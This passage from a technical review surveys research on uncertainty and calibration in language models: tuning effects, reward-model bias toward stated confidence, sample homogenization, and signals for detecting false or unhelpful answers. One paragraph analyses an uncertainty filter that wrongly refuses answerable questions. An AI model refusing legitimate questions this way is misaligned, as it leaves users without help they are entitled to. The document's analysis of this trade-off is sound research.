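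Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested which training stage harms calibration. They tuned LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of data from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, and from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration error on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, recalling names in Wikipedia text, and answering multiple-choice questions. Tuning all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and further passes through the data usually made calibration worse. OpenAssistant did less harm, which they attribute to its more varied answers. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, kept calibration nearly stable. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did not significantly worsen calibration further.

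These results suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration more than RLHF does, but the comparison is biased in RLHF's favour. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computation, and their experiments suggest that LoRA protects calibration. The model was also already miscalibrated when RLHF began.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) compared Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF and found that its probabilities were generally worse calibrated afterwards. The paper also tested whether ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than its agreement across samples. Stated confidence was a probability the model gave after listing four guesses, and agreement was the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. Stated confidence had a lower ECE on trivia (0.054 versus 0.140), science exam questions (0.065 versus 0.256) and TruthfulQA (0.203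 versus 0.451).

The advantage did not hold for Claude 1 on the science questions when it gave a single guess. Its stated confidence had a higher ECE than its sample agreement did (0.265 versus 0.216). These figures also compare two signals within a tuned model, so they don't show what tuning did to stated confidence.

### Newer comparisons of base and tuned models

A tuned model that writes longer answers than the reference can look miscalibrated even if its answers mean the same thing. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) therefore measures calibration on a score chosen for the task. A judge model rates how well one sampled answer agrees with each of the tuned model's other samples, and the average of these ratings is the predicted score. The judge then compares the same answer with the reference to get the actual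 score. If answers with a predicted score of 0.8 have an average actual score of 0.6, the calibration error for that group is 0.2.

Wang and Holmes applied this measure to Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning. Calibration error rose much less than the 0.1 to 0.2 they read from Tian and colleagues' results, except on TruthfulQA, the one dataset where tuning clearly improved the answers. They conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the harm. Their conclusion is plausible, but they changed the model as well as the measure. Tian and colleagues also grouped answers with the same meaning, at least in their main tables, so differences in wording may explain only part of the gap.

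Two comparisons from 2026 kept more of the set-up fixed. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school science (ARC-Easy), academic subjects (MMLU) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA). All the questions were multiple choice. Likelihood confidence is the normalized probability of the chosen option, and stated confidence is the number that the model gives when asked. These are the calibration errors in percent:

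| Model | Benchmark | Likelihood, base | Likelihood, tuned | Stated, base | Stated, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 6.9 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 4.4 | 21.3 | 40.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 1.6 | 12.7 | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 8.4 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 1.2 | 22.3 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 5.1 | 15.2 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
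| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 8.5 | 33.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.5 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 7.7 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 15.9 |

Likelihood confidence became less calibrated in all nine comparisons, by amounts from 0.5 to 21 percentage points. Stated confidence became better calibrated in six.

The improvement in the calibration of stated confidence may not mean much. On ARC-Easy, Llama's accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. This shrank the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 33 points to about 8, which accounts for nearly all of the change in ECE. On MMLU, where the model was less accurate, a similar rise in confidence made ECE worse. Tuning raised stated confidence in every comparison, and whether this improved ECE depended on how low confidence had been and how accurate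 the model was.

Moore and colleagues covered more models, comparing 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their tuned versions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, many confidence measures were less calibrated after tuning when the model chose from listed options, but some improved when it had to write the answer itself. Their summary, that tuning significantly degrades calibration, fits the multiple-choice results better than the open-ended ones. Most of their measures also weren't designed as probabilities of being right. One is the entropy over the whole vocabulary divided by its maximum, and there is little reason to expect such a number to match accuracy in any model.

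Some of the effect comes from the chat format. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when it is presented as the user's. Comparing a base model given plain text with a tuned model given a conversation therefore changes the format as well as the weights.

### How reward models favour stated confidence

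In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the rise in stated confidence. They first compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO and the other with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, the models' stated confidence ranged over much of a 0-to-10 scale before preference training, but was mostly at the top of the scale afterwards.

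They then tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. They added an instruction to state confidence and attached a random confidence score to each response, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of a response differed only in the score, the reward models consistently gave more reward to the copy with the high score, whether the response was a preferred or a rejected one. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response had the low one, the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than they did without scores.

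Under the odds formula above, even a small bonus for "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 3" can make the high score far more likely. But the prompts used for standard PPO in these experiments didn't ask for a confidence score, so the bias towards high scores could not have acted directly. That bias may be part of a wider preference for confident wording, which the experiment didn't isolate.

The repairs that Leng and colleagues tried give the explanation some support. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward $\hat{r}$, and adjusts it:

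$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response's reward is 0.5 below average, stating 90% confidence lowers it by another 0.4, while stating 10% raises it by 0.4. Both methods gave better calibration than PPO with the same confidence prompts and an uncorrected reward model. Neither method needs answers labeled as right or wrong. Both train the model to state higher confidence where reward is high, which makes confidence a better guide to truth only if the reward model tends to score true answers higher.

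### Whether uncertainty still ranks wrong answers higher

Tomani and colleagues tested discrimination on Llama 2 with five question sets. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. After RLHF, the 70-billion-parameter model had lower predictive entropy and its samples expressed fewer distinct meanings, so its distribution had clearly narrowed. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

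| Questions | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Negative log-likelihood, base | Negative log-likelihood, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Scholarly knowledge (SciQA) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Conversations about a passage (CoQA) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
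| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The mean for semantic entropy barely changed, which supports the authors' conclusion that RLHF preserves the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the mean hides a fall of 0.11 on CoQA and a rise of the same size on StrategyQA. Semantic entropy was also of no use on the mathematics problems before or after RLHF. (Unanswerable questions and harmful prompts, which the authors tested separately, gave different patterns.)

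The large gain for negative log-likelihood may have little to do with better uncertainty estimates. As Moore and colleagues note, base models often fail to stop after an answer and write more questions. The base model's score may therefore cover a lot of text unrelated to the answer. The two models also make different mistakes, so Ashukha and colleagues' warning about comparing AUROCs across models applies here too.

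Other results differ on the direction of the change. Tian and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's probabilities became less useful for deciding when to withhold answers after RLHF, while Wang and Holmes found that selective prediction with Llama 3.1 70B stayed about the same or improved on every dataset. Both studies used average accuracy under withholding, which also depends on how often the model is right, so neither result isolates the ranking.

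Stated confidence may lose more in instruction tuning. Leng and colleagues report that standard PPO generally improved accuracy but lowered the AUROC of stated confidence. When a model says 9 or 10 out of 10 for almost every answer, many right and wrong answers tie, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Better calibration sometimes came with worse ranking. For Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sample agreement (0.071 versus 0.151), but a lower average accuracy under withholding (0.79 versus 0.87).

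### When every sample gives the same answer

Sampling methods measure how much a model's answers vary, so they provide no signal when the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, calls this response homogenization and counts the questions for which ten sampled answers all fall into a single cluster. In the main experiment, this happened on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions with the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, at a temperature of 1 and with answers capped at 40 tokens.

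Liu also compared models and training stages on the first 200 questions. Zephyr is a chat model built from Mistral-7B, and Tülu 3 8B is built from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Stage | Questions with a single cluster | Mean clusters (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
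| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |

The change in Qwen3-14B is too large to be chance, and the same rule and numerical precision applied to both versions. But the rate among fully tuned models ranges from 0.5% to 28.5%, so knowing that a model is tuned does little to predict how severe its homogenization is.

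Liu identifies DPO as the cause, but the table supports this only weakly. In Zephyr, DPO raised the number of single-cluster questions from three to eight out of 200, but the mean number of clusters fell about as much during SFT as during DPO. In Tülu 3, the last stages slightly increased diversity. Qwen has not published an SFT-only version of the 14B model, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the largest drop.

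The rates also depend on the clustering rule. Liu's main rule joins two answers if they share at least 40% of the pairs of neighbouring characters that occur in either one. "It was in 1996" and "It was in 1998" share 12 of 14 pairs, so the rule treats them as the same answer. On the 200-question set, this rule gave 28.5%, while clustering by mutual entailment gave 6% to 9%. Clustering by text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) gave 79% on the full set. The true rate is uncertain because entailment splits answers that differ in detail, and embeddings can merge answers that only share a topic.

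In a smaller test with 50 questions, the answers formed a single cluster for 78% of questions with one embedding model and 92% with another. The correlation between the two models' cluster counts for individual questions was only 0.03. Liu takes this as two independent confirmations of homogenization, but the low correlation also means that the two models gave nearly unrelated results for which questions had more varied answers.

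Short answers inflate the rate too. On 50 questions, it fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200. Part of this fall is mechanical, since longer texts share a smaller proportion of their character pairs. Raising the sampling temperature helped less. With five samples per question, the rate went from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5.

Proskurina and colleagues found a milder narrowing with a different method. They had each model write five explanations for its chosen answer and measured how many word sequences the explanations shared. Explanations for the same question shared more wording after tuning in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though this doesn't establish that they became closer in meaning. On CommonsenseQA, the difference shrank but remained significant when they kept only questions where the model chose the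 same answer before and after tuning and matched the explanations for length.

### Token entropy against sampling

In Liu's main experiment, 40% of questions had a single cluster. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.500 by construction. Token entropy still varied across these questions and had an AUROC of 0.603. On the remaining questions the two signals were close, at 0.587 for token entropy and 0.572 for semantic entropy.

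Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, against 0.548 for semantic entropy. A simpler method that compares the main answer with five samples had 0.588, which was not significantly worse than token entropy. All of these signals are weak, and part of token entropy's result may come from length. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, adding token entropy to length did not significantly improve predictions of correctness. On 500 mathematics problems, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724 and length had 0.849, and adding entropy to length raised AUROC by only 0.002.

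Liu explains the advantage by arguing that DPO destroys diversity among responses but leaves much of the uncertainty at each token. In the Zephyr models, mean token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is 66% of the base value. Semantic entropy fell less, from 2.17 to 1.90, which is 87% of the base value. It can't exceed 2.30 with ten samples, which may hide some narrowing, but these figures don't show that response diversity fell more than token entropy. The explanation may fit Qwen3-14B better, but Liu measured token entropy by stage only for Zephyr.

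The AUROCs are also in doubt because they depend on labels from a small judge model, Llama 3.2 3B. The cluster rates need no labels, so they are unaffected. On 175 questions where the reference answers gave a clear verdict, the judge agreed with it 77% of the time, with an only moderate kappa of 0.487. If the reference verdicts are right and the judge's errors are random, a measured AUROC of 0.603 corresponds to a true value of about 0.69.

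Homogenization also does not always make semantic entropy useless over a whole test. Let $c_b$ be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and $c_g$ the same share for right answers. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, so the highest possible AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = (1 - c_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_b\, c_g$$

If 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers have zero entropy, the limit is 0.68. If 60% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones have zero entropy, the limit is about 0.97, and agreement among samples is good evidence that an answer is right.

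Liu's figures suggest that TruthfulQA is close to the unfavourable case. The AUROCs, the 40% rate and the 54.6% of answers judged right imply that all samples agreed for roughly 38% of wrong answers and 42% of right ones. Agreement was almost unrelated to truth, as one might expect from questions chosen to invite common falsehoods. Liu advises against relying on sampling if more than 5% of questions have a single cluster. That cut-off is hard to justify, because a model's samples can agree on many questions and still vary on most of those it gets wrong.

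### A base-versus-tuned test

Anyone with access to both versions of an open-weight model can run the following test on at least a few hundred of their own prompts. With 200 prompts, a single-cluster rate of 4% has a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%.

1. Get the base model, the final tuned model and, if the developer published them, the versions in between. Run all of them at the same numerical precision. Give the base model a few worked examples so that it answers in the right form, and cut off anything it writes after the answer. Moore and colleagues do this by asking for the answer in curly brackets and ignoring everything after the closing one.
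2. Run the tuned model twice, once in its chat format and once with the same plain text as the base model. The difference between these two runs shows the effect of the format, and the difference between the plain-text runs shows the effect of tuning.
3. For each prompt, generate one main answer and ten further samples at a temperature of 1. Set the length limit high enough that it rarely cuts off an answer. Label all the main answers with the same judge, check some by hand, and record accuracy and length for each model.
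4. To test calibration, compute ECE and the Brier score for each version. Then fit a temperature on half of the prompts and recompute both on the other half. If the tuned model's error falls to about the base model's level, tuning mainly changed the scale of the confidence scores, and the fitted temperature is a sufficient repair for similar prompts.
5. To test discrimination, compute AUROC for each signal and for length alone. Resample whole prompts to get an interval for the difference between the base and tuned models. Because the two models make different mistakes, also compute the likelihood of the tuned model's answers under both models. The answers and labels are then identical, so if the base model's likelihood clearly gives a higher AUROC, tuning has removed useful information from the probabilities.
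6. To test diversity, cluster the samples by mutual entailment and by one other rule, and read the answers in some of the single clusters. Report the single-cluster rate separately for right and wrong answers, and put both into the formula for the highest possible AUROC. If the limit is low, drawing more samples from the same model will do little to raise it, and a token-based signal, a probe or a second model is a better use of the computation.

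Users of a closed model usually can't get the base version, so they can't find out what tuning changed. They can still run steps 3 and 6 on the tuned model, along with the parts of steps 4 and 5 that its interface allows. These are enough to decide whether a signal works on that model.

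## How well uncertainty finds false answers

On factual questions with one right answer, the better uncertainty signals often reach an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.9. They do much worse on questions with several right answers and on programming problems, so an AUROC measured on one type of question does not reliably predict the AUROC on another. A model that has learned a falsehood may also show no uncertainty about it.

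### Science and school subjects

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The sets range in difficulty from school arithmetic problems to GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The study covers up to 20 open-weight models, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

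In the first experiment, each model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, and the probability of that letter served as its confidence. Most tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. Calibration error was higher on mathematics and GPQA than on MMLU, where more of the questions test recall. This comparison disadvantages models that don't reason before answering, because they had to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same extreme probabilities as ordinary tuned models, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 put more probability on the other letters and were better calibrated.

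Müller and colleagues argue that raising the temperature could not correct such extreme probabilities, but they did not test this. Raising it largely corrected the probabilities of the assistant that Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022, so it is worth trying before giving up on a model's probabilities.

In the second experiment, 12 tuned and reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers took 250 questions from each set and drew ten responses to every prompt, which gave 685,000 responses in total. They compared four confidence scores:

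- **Answer frequency**, the share of the ten responses that gave the same answer, had the best calibration. Higher agreement went with more correct answers on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions.
- **Verbalized confidence** clustered on a few high values and had no meaningful relation to correctness in the instruction-tuned models. It did somewhat better in the gpt-oss reasoning models, especially on the hardest questions.
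- **P(True)** was close to 1 for most responses in several models and was also unrelated to correctness.
- **Claim-conditioned probability** fell almost to zero in long responses, because it multiplies a confidence for every token.

The result for answer frequency is less general than it looks because, on the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. Agreement there meant only giving the same yes-or-no verdict. With four options, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time and would always give the same verdict. The arithmetic sets are better evidence for open questions because the models had to produce a number.

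How well uncertainty predicts errors also varies by subject. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, measured the entropy of Phi-4, Mistral and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. They attribute the difference to how much reasoning a subject requires. Entropy may be high when a model hasn't learned a fact but low when it makes a mistake in a calculation.

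### Trivia, mathematics and code

*The Origins of Stochasticity* compares 21 signals on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval). Unit tests decide whether a program is correct. Four small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 only answered directly. These are AUROCs for Qwen3-4B:

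| Signal | Trivia, direct | Trivia, reasoned | Maths, direct | Maths, reasoned | Code, direct | Code, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
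| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Sequence likelihood and P(True) worked best for direct answers to trivia questions. When the model reasoned before answering, the two sampling methods were clearly better. Reasoning makes the response much longer, so sequence likelihood probably reflects the wording of the explanation more than doubt about the answer. P(True) may have done worse because, as Müller and colleagues suggest, a model commits to its line of reasoning and then rates the conclusion as true.

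The paper ranks the degree-matrix score and a closely related score first overall, based on an average of seven metrics across several models and tasks. But for short factual answers from Qwen3-4B, plain sequence likelihood had a higher AUROC and needed only one response.

Neither of the two sampling methods in the table did better than chance on code; their AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.05. One likely cause is that two programs can do the same thing with very different text, and an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences does not reliably detect that they are equivalent. Running the sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would test agreement more directly. BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own assessment of its answer, had an AUROC of 0.76 when the model answered directly but 0.45 when it reasoned first.

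In the column for direct answers to mathematics problems, the AUROCs for verbalized confidence and P(True) are not comparable with the others. Only about 4% of the answers scored by semantic entropy were right, so even a perfect signal could raise their average accuracy under withholding to only about 17%. The paper reports 31% for verbalized confidence and 38% for P(True), so these two signals must have been tested on different, more accurate answers.

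DeepSeek-V3 separates right from wrong trivia answers less well than the small models do, as measured by AUROC. The degree-matrix score reached 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.76 for Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests the opposite. DeepSeek-V3 did better on other metrics, such as average accuracy under withholding, but those rise when a model gets more answers right.

### Questions with several right answers

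Trivia benchmarks mostly avoid questions such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", to which a model can give either of two right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests what such questions do to uncertainty signals. It contains 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that is too vague to answer. GPT-5 wrote the questions from an existing dataset, and people checked and edited them. Five tuned models answered in one sentence, and GPT-5 judged the answers. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, with one right answer before the slash and several after it:

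| Model | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.63 |

On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence was the best signal in the table by a wide margin. The model made only 28 errors on these questions, so the 95% interval for the signal's AUROC runs from about 0.85 to 0.99. The AUROC was lower on questions with several right answers, where the model made 44 errors and the interval is about 0.53 to 0.72, and the drop is too large to be chance. Verbalized confidence can therefore work well for some models and questions, even though it failed for the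 tuned models in the science benchmark.

The paper's explanation is that a model divides probability among the right answers it knows. If it knows $N$ right answers and finds them equally likely, each has probability $1/N$, and the negative log-likelihood of whichever one it gives is $\log N$. When the model is asked to name one of the two factions in the Civil War, that is 0.69 nats, even if it knows both. Repeated samples will also name different factions, so semantic entropy rises by the same amount, and a right answer can look as uncertain as a wrong guess.

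The two largest models lost the most. The paper suggests that smaller models may have learned only one of the right answers and repeat it, while larger ones have learned several and alternate between them. This fits the probability and sampling signals, but it doesn't explain the fall in verbalized confidence, because a model can state high confidence that "the Royalists" is a right answer even if it has learned another one.

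Label errors may be part of the reason. The judge marked an answer wrong if it was missing from the reference list, and the human check of the judge used the same lists. If a list was incomplete, a model with wide knowledge could confidently give a correct answer that was counted as an error. This would fit the accuracy results. When several answers were acceptable, accuracy rose from 69% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 95% to 92% for GPT-4.1. Reading the 44 GPT-4.1 answers marked wrong would show how many were correct but missing from the lists.

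A smaller test found the same problem in the newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but it covered only signals that need no token probabilities. Performance was measured by the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When questions had several right answers, the ratio for the degree-matrix score fell from 0.69 to 0.27 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.62 to 0.18 for GPT-5.6. The ratio for verbalized confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.21 for GPT-5.6.

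An uncertainty threshold set on prompts that allow only one answer will flag a lot of right answers to prompts that allow many answers, so an evaluator should separate the two kinds of prompt before using a threshold.

### Ambiguous questions

The vague questions in *Why Don't You Know?* lack a detail needed to answer them. One example asks which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in "that region", has official recognition in India, without naming the region. The best response is to ask which region is meant. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification. Qwen2.5 14B asked for clarification or otherwise declined to commit to an answer in 0.7% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.5%.

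The prompt told the models to answer in one sentence and "provide only the answer", which made clarifying questions unlikely. The paper describes the models as uninstructed because nobody told them to look for ambiguity, but they might ask more clarifying questions in response to a user's normal message.

To test the signals, the paper mixes the vague questions with those that have one right answer and counts any definite answer to a vague question as bad. GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence has an AUROC of 0.66 on this mixture. The 567 bad responses consist of 28 ordinary errors and 539 answers to vague questions, and the mixed AUROC is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

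$$\frac{28 \times 0.92 + 539 \times A}{567} = 0.66$$

Solving for $A$ gives about 0.65. GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence therefore separates ordinary errors from right answers very well, but it separates answers to vague questions from right answers only weakly. For semantic entropy with GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives about 0.71 for vague questions, compared with 0.73 for ordinary errors. With Llama 3.3 70B, it gives about 0.73 for vague questions, compared with 0.85 for ordinary errors.

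The paper concludes that ambiguity "deflates" uncertainty. Answers to vague questions do tend to be less uncertain than wrong answers, but the calculated values show that they still tend to be more uncertain than right answers to clear questions. The score alone doesn't show whether high uncertainty comes from a missing fact, a missing detail in the question or a choice between good answers.

### Questions that nobody can answer

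Some questions are impossible to answer, such as what career a person not yet born will choose. Tomani and colleagues tested whether uncertainty signals can distinguish these questions from answerable ones. After RLHF, a count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy.

Hedging identifies unanswerable questions better than semantic entropy does, even though it was of little use in the tests of correctness. A tuned model often responds to an unanswerable question by explaining that nobody can know. Such responses contain many hedges but all mean much the same thing, so semantic entropy is low.

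The test labels each question as answerable or not, so it doesn't measure how well a hedge count finds bad responses. "Nobody can know this yet" is a good response to an unanswerable question, but it gets a high uncertainty score because it hedges. The failures that matter most are definite answers without any hedge, which a hedge count will miss. An evaluator who wants to find them should instead label each response by whether it invents an answer.

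A filter with a threshold on the hedge count caught about half of the unanswerable questions and refused 10% of the answerable ones. Its usefulness depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they made up 5% of 1,000 questions, the filter would catch 25 of the 50 unanswerable questions but also refuse 95 of the 950 answerable ones, so only 21% of its refusals would be justified. If half of the questions were unanswerable, 83% of its refusals would be justified. The filter could make sense for a service that receives many speculative questions, but it would annoy the users of a general assistant.

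### Falsehoods that the model repeats with confidence

A signal can also fail in the opposite way, by staying low when the answer is false. This often happened with Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA in Liu's experiment.

TruthfulQA was built to produce such errors, but they occur on ordinary trivia too. Consider again the AUROC of 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3's degree-matrix score on TriviaQA. If the score only distinguished questions where all samples agreed from questions where they didn't, AUROC would be

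$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\text{wrong}} - f_{\text{right}})$$

where $f_{\text{wrong}}$ and $f_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers with some disagreement. An AUROC of 0.57 would mean that disagreement was only 14 percentage points more common among wrong answers than among right ones. The real score is finer than this, so the calculation is rough. It still suggests that DeepSeek-V3 gave many of its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

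The usual explanation for a confident false answer is that the model learned the wrong answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause. The researchers looked for questions that a model could consistently answer correctly, then made a seemingly trivial change to the prompt. In some cases, the model then gave a wrong answer with high certainty. This happened across several models and datasets, and existing methods for reducing hallucinations worked less well on these errors than on others. These cases are a problem for the idea that uncertainty measures missing knowledge, because the model had the knowledge and showed little uncertainty but was still wrong.

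The rate of confident false answers depends on the threshold for "confident", so rates are hard to compare across studies. To get a usable figure, an evaluator can sort answers by uncertainty and check the most certain tenth against a reliable source. If 8% of all answers are false and 7% of the most certain tenth are false, low uncertainty gives users almost no protection. A signal can fail this test despite a respectable AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of true and false answers across the whole range of uncertainty, and its value may come from errors that are easy to detect.

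Asking the model to check its own answers may not help either, given the P(True) results in the science benchmark. A document search or a model from another developer is a better check.

### How often current models guess

A model can also act on its own uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. A model that always guesses has a rate of 100%, and one that declines whenever it doesn't know has a rate of 0%.

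The firm's autumn 2026 figures differ widely between leading models. The first comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026):

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
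| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly, but the first has a rate of 59% and the second a rate of 4%. The first gives a false answer to 29.5% of all questions, so 37% of the answers it gives are false. The second gives a false answer to 2% of all questions, so only about 4% of its answers are false, and a reader can rely on them far more.

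A low rate alone doesn't show that a model recognizes what it doesn't know, because a model can also get a low rate by declining many questions it could have answered. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate has to be read together with accuracy, and ideally with a test of how often the model is right when forced to answer the questions it declined.

If a model declines most of the questions it is unsure about, the false answers it still gives will mostly be confident ones, which are the hardest for an uncertainty signal to detect. The AUROC over its answers may then be lower than for a model that guesses freely, even though the model that declines may be much more reliable. Comparisons of signals across models should therefore report the share of questions each model declined and its accuracy on the rest.

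## How well uncertainty finds unhelpful answers

Helpfulness is harder to track than truth because most requests, like the one for a bakery name, have many good answers. Heo and colleagues give the example of two responses, one saying that exercise strengthens muscles and the other that it reduces stress. Both do what the user asked, but semantic entropy counts them as disagreement.

Unhelpful answers can also have low uncertainty. If a user describes a quarrel with a landlord and asks what to do, a model may give the same general tips in all ten samples. Semantic entropy is then zero, even though the tips ignore the details of the quarrel. In a test that mixes such prompts with requests for ideas, good answers could easily get higher uncertainty than bad ones, and AUROC would fall below 0.5.

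Researchers have mostly tested narrower failures, such as breaking an explicit instruction or misreading what the user meant.

### Breaking an explicit instruction

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each combines a task, such as writing a résumé, with instructions that a short program can check, such as including certain keywords or avoiding punctuation. Heo and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, which followed the instructions 54% to 64% of the time. They measured how well six signals identified the failures.

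Most signals were close to useless. The paper gives the range of AUROCs as 0.43 to 0.53, but five of the 24 values in its table are higher. The highest is 0.61, for sequence likelihood on Llama 2 Chat 13B. With this many prompts, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, so 0.61 is probably a real effect. The AUROC of 0.43 for perplexity on two models, where failures tended to have lower perplexity than successes, is probably a real effect too.

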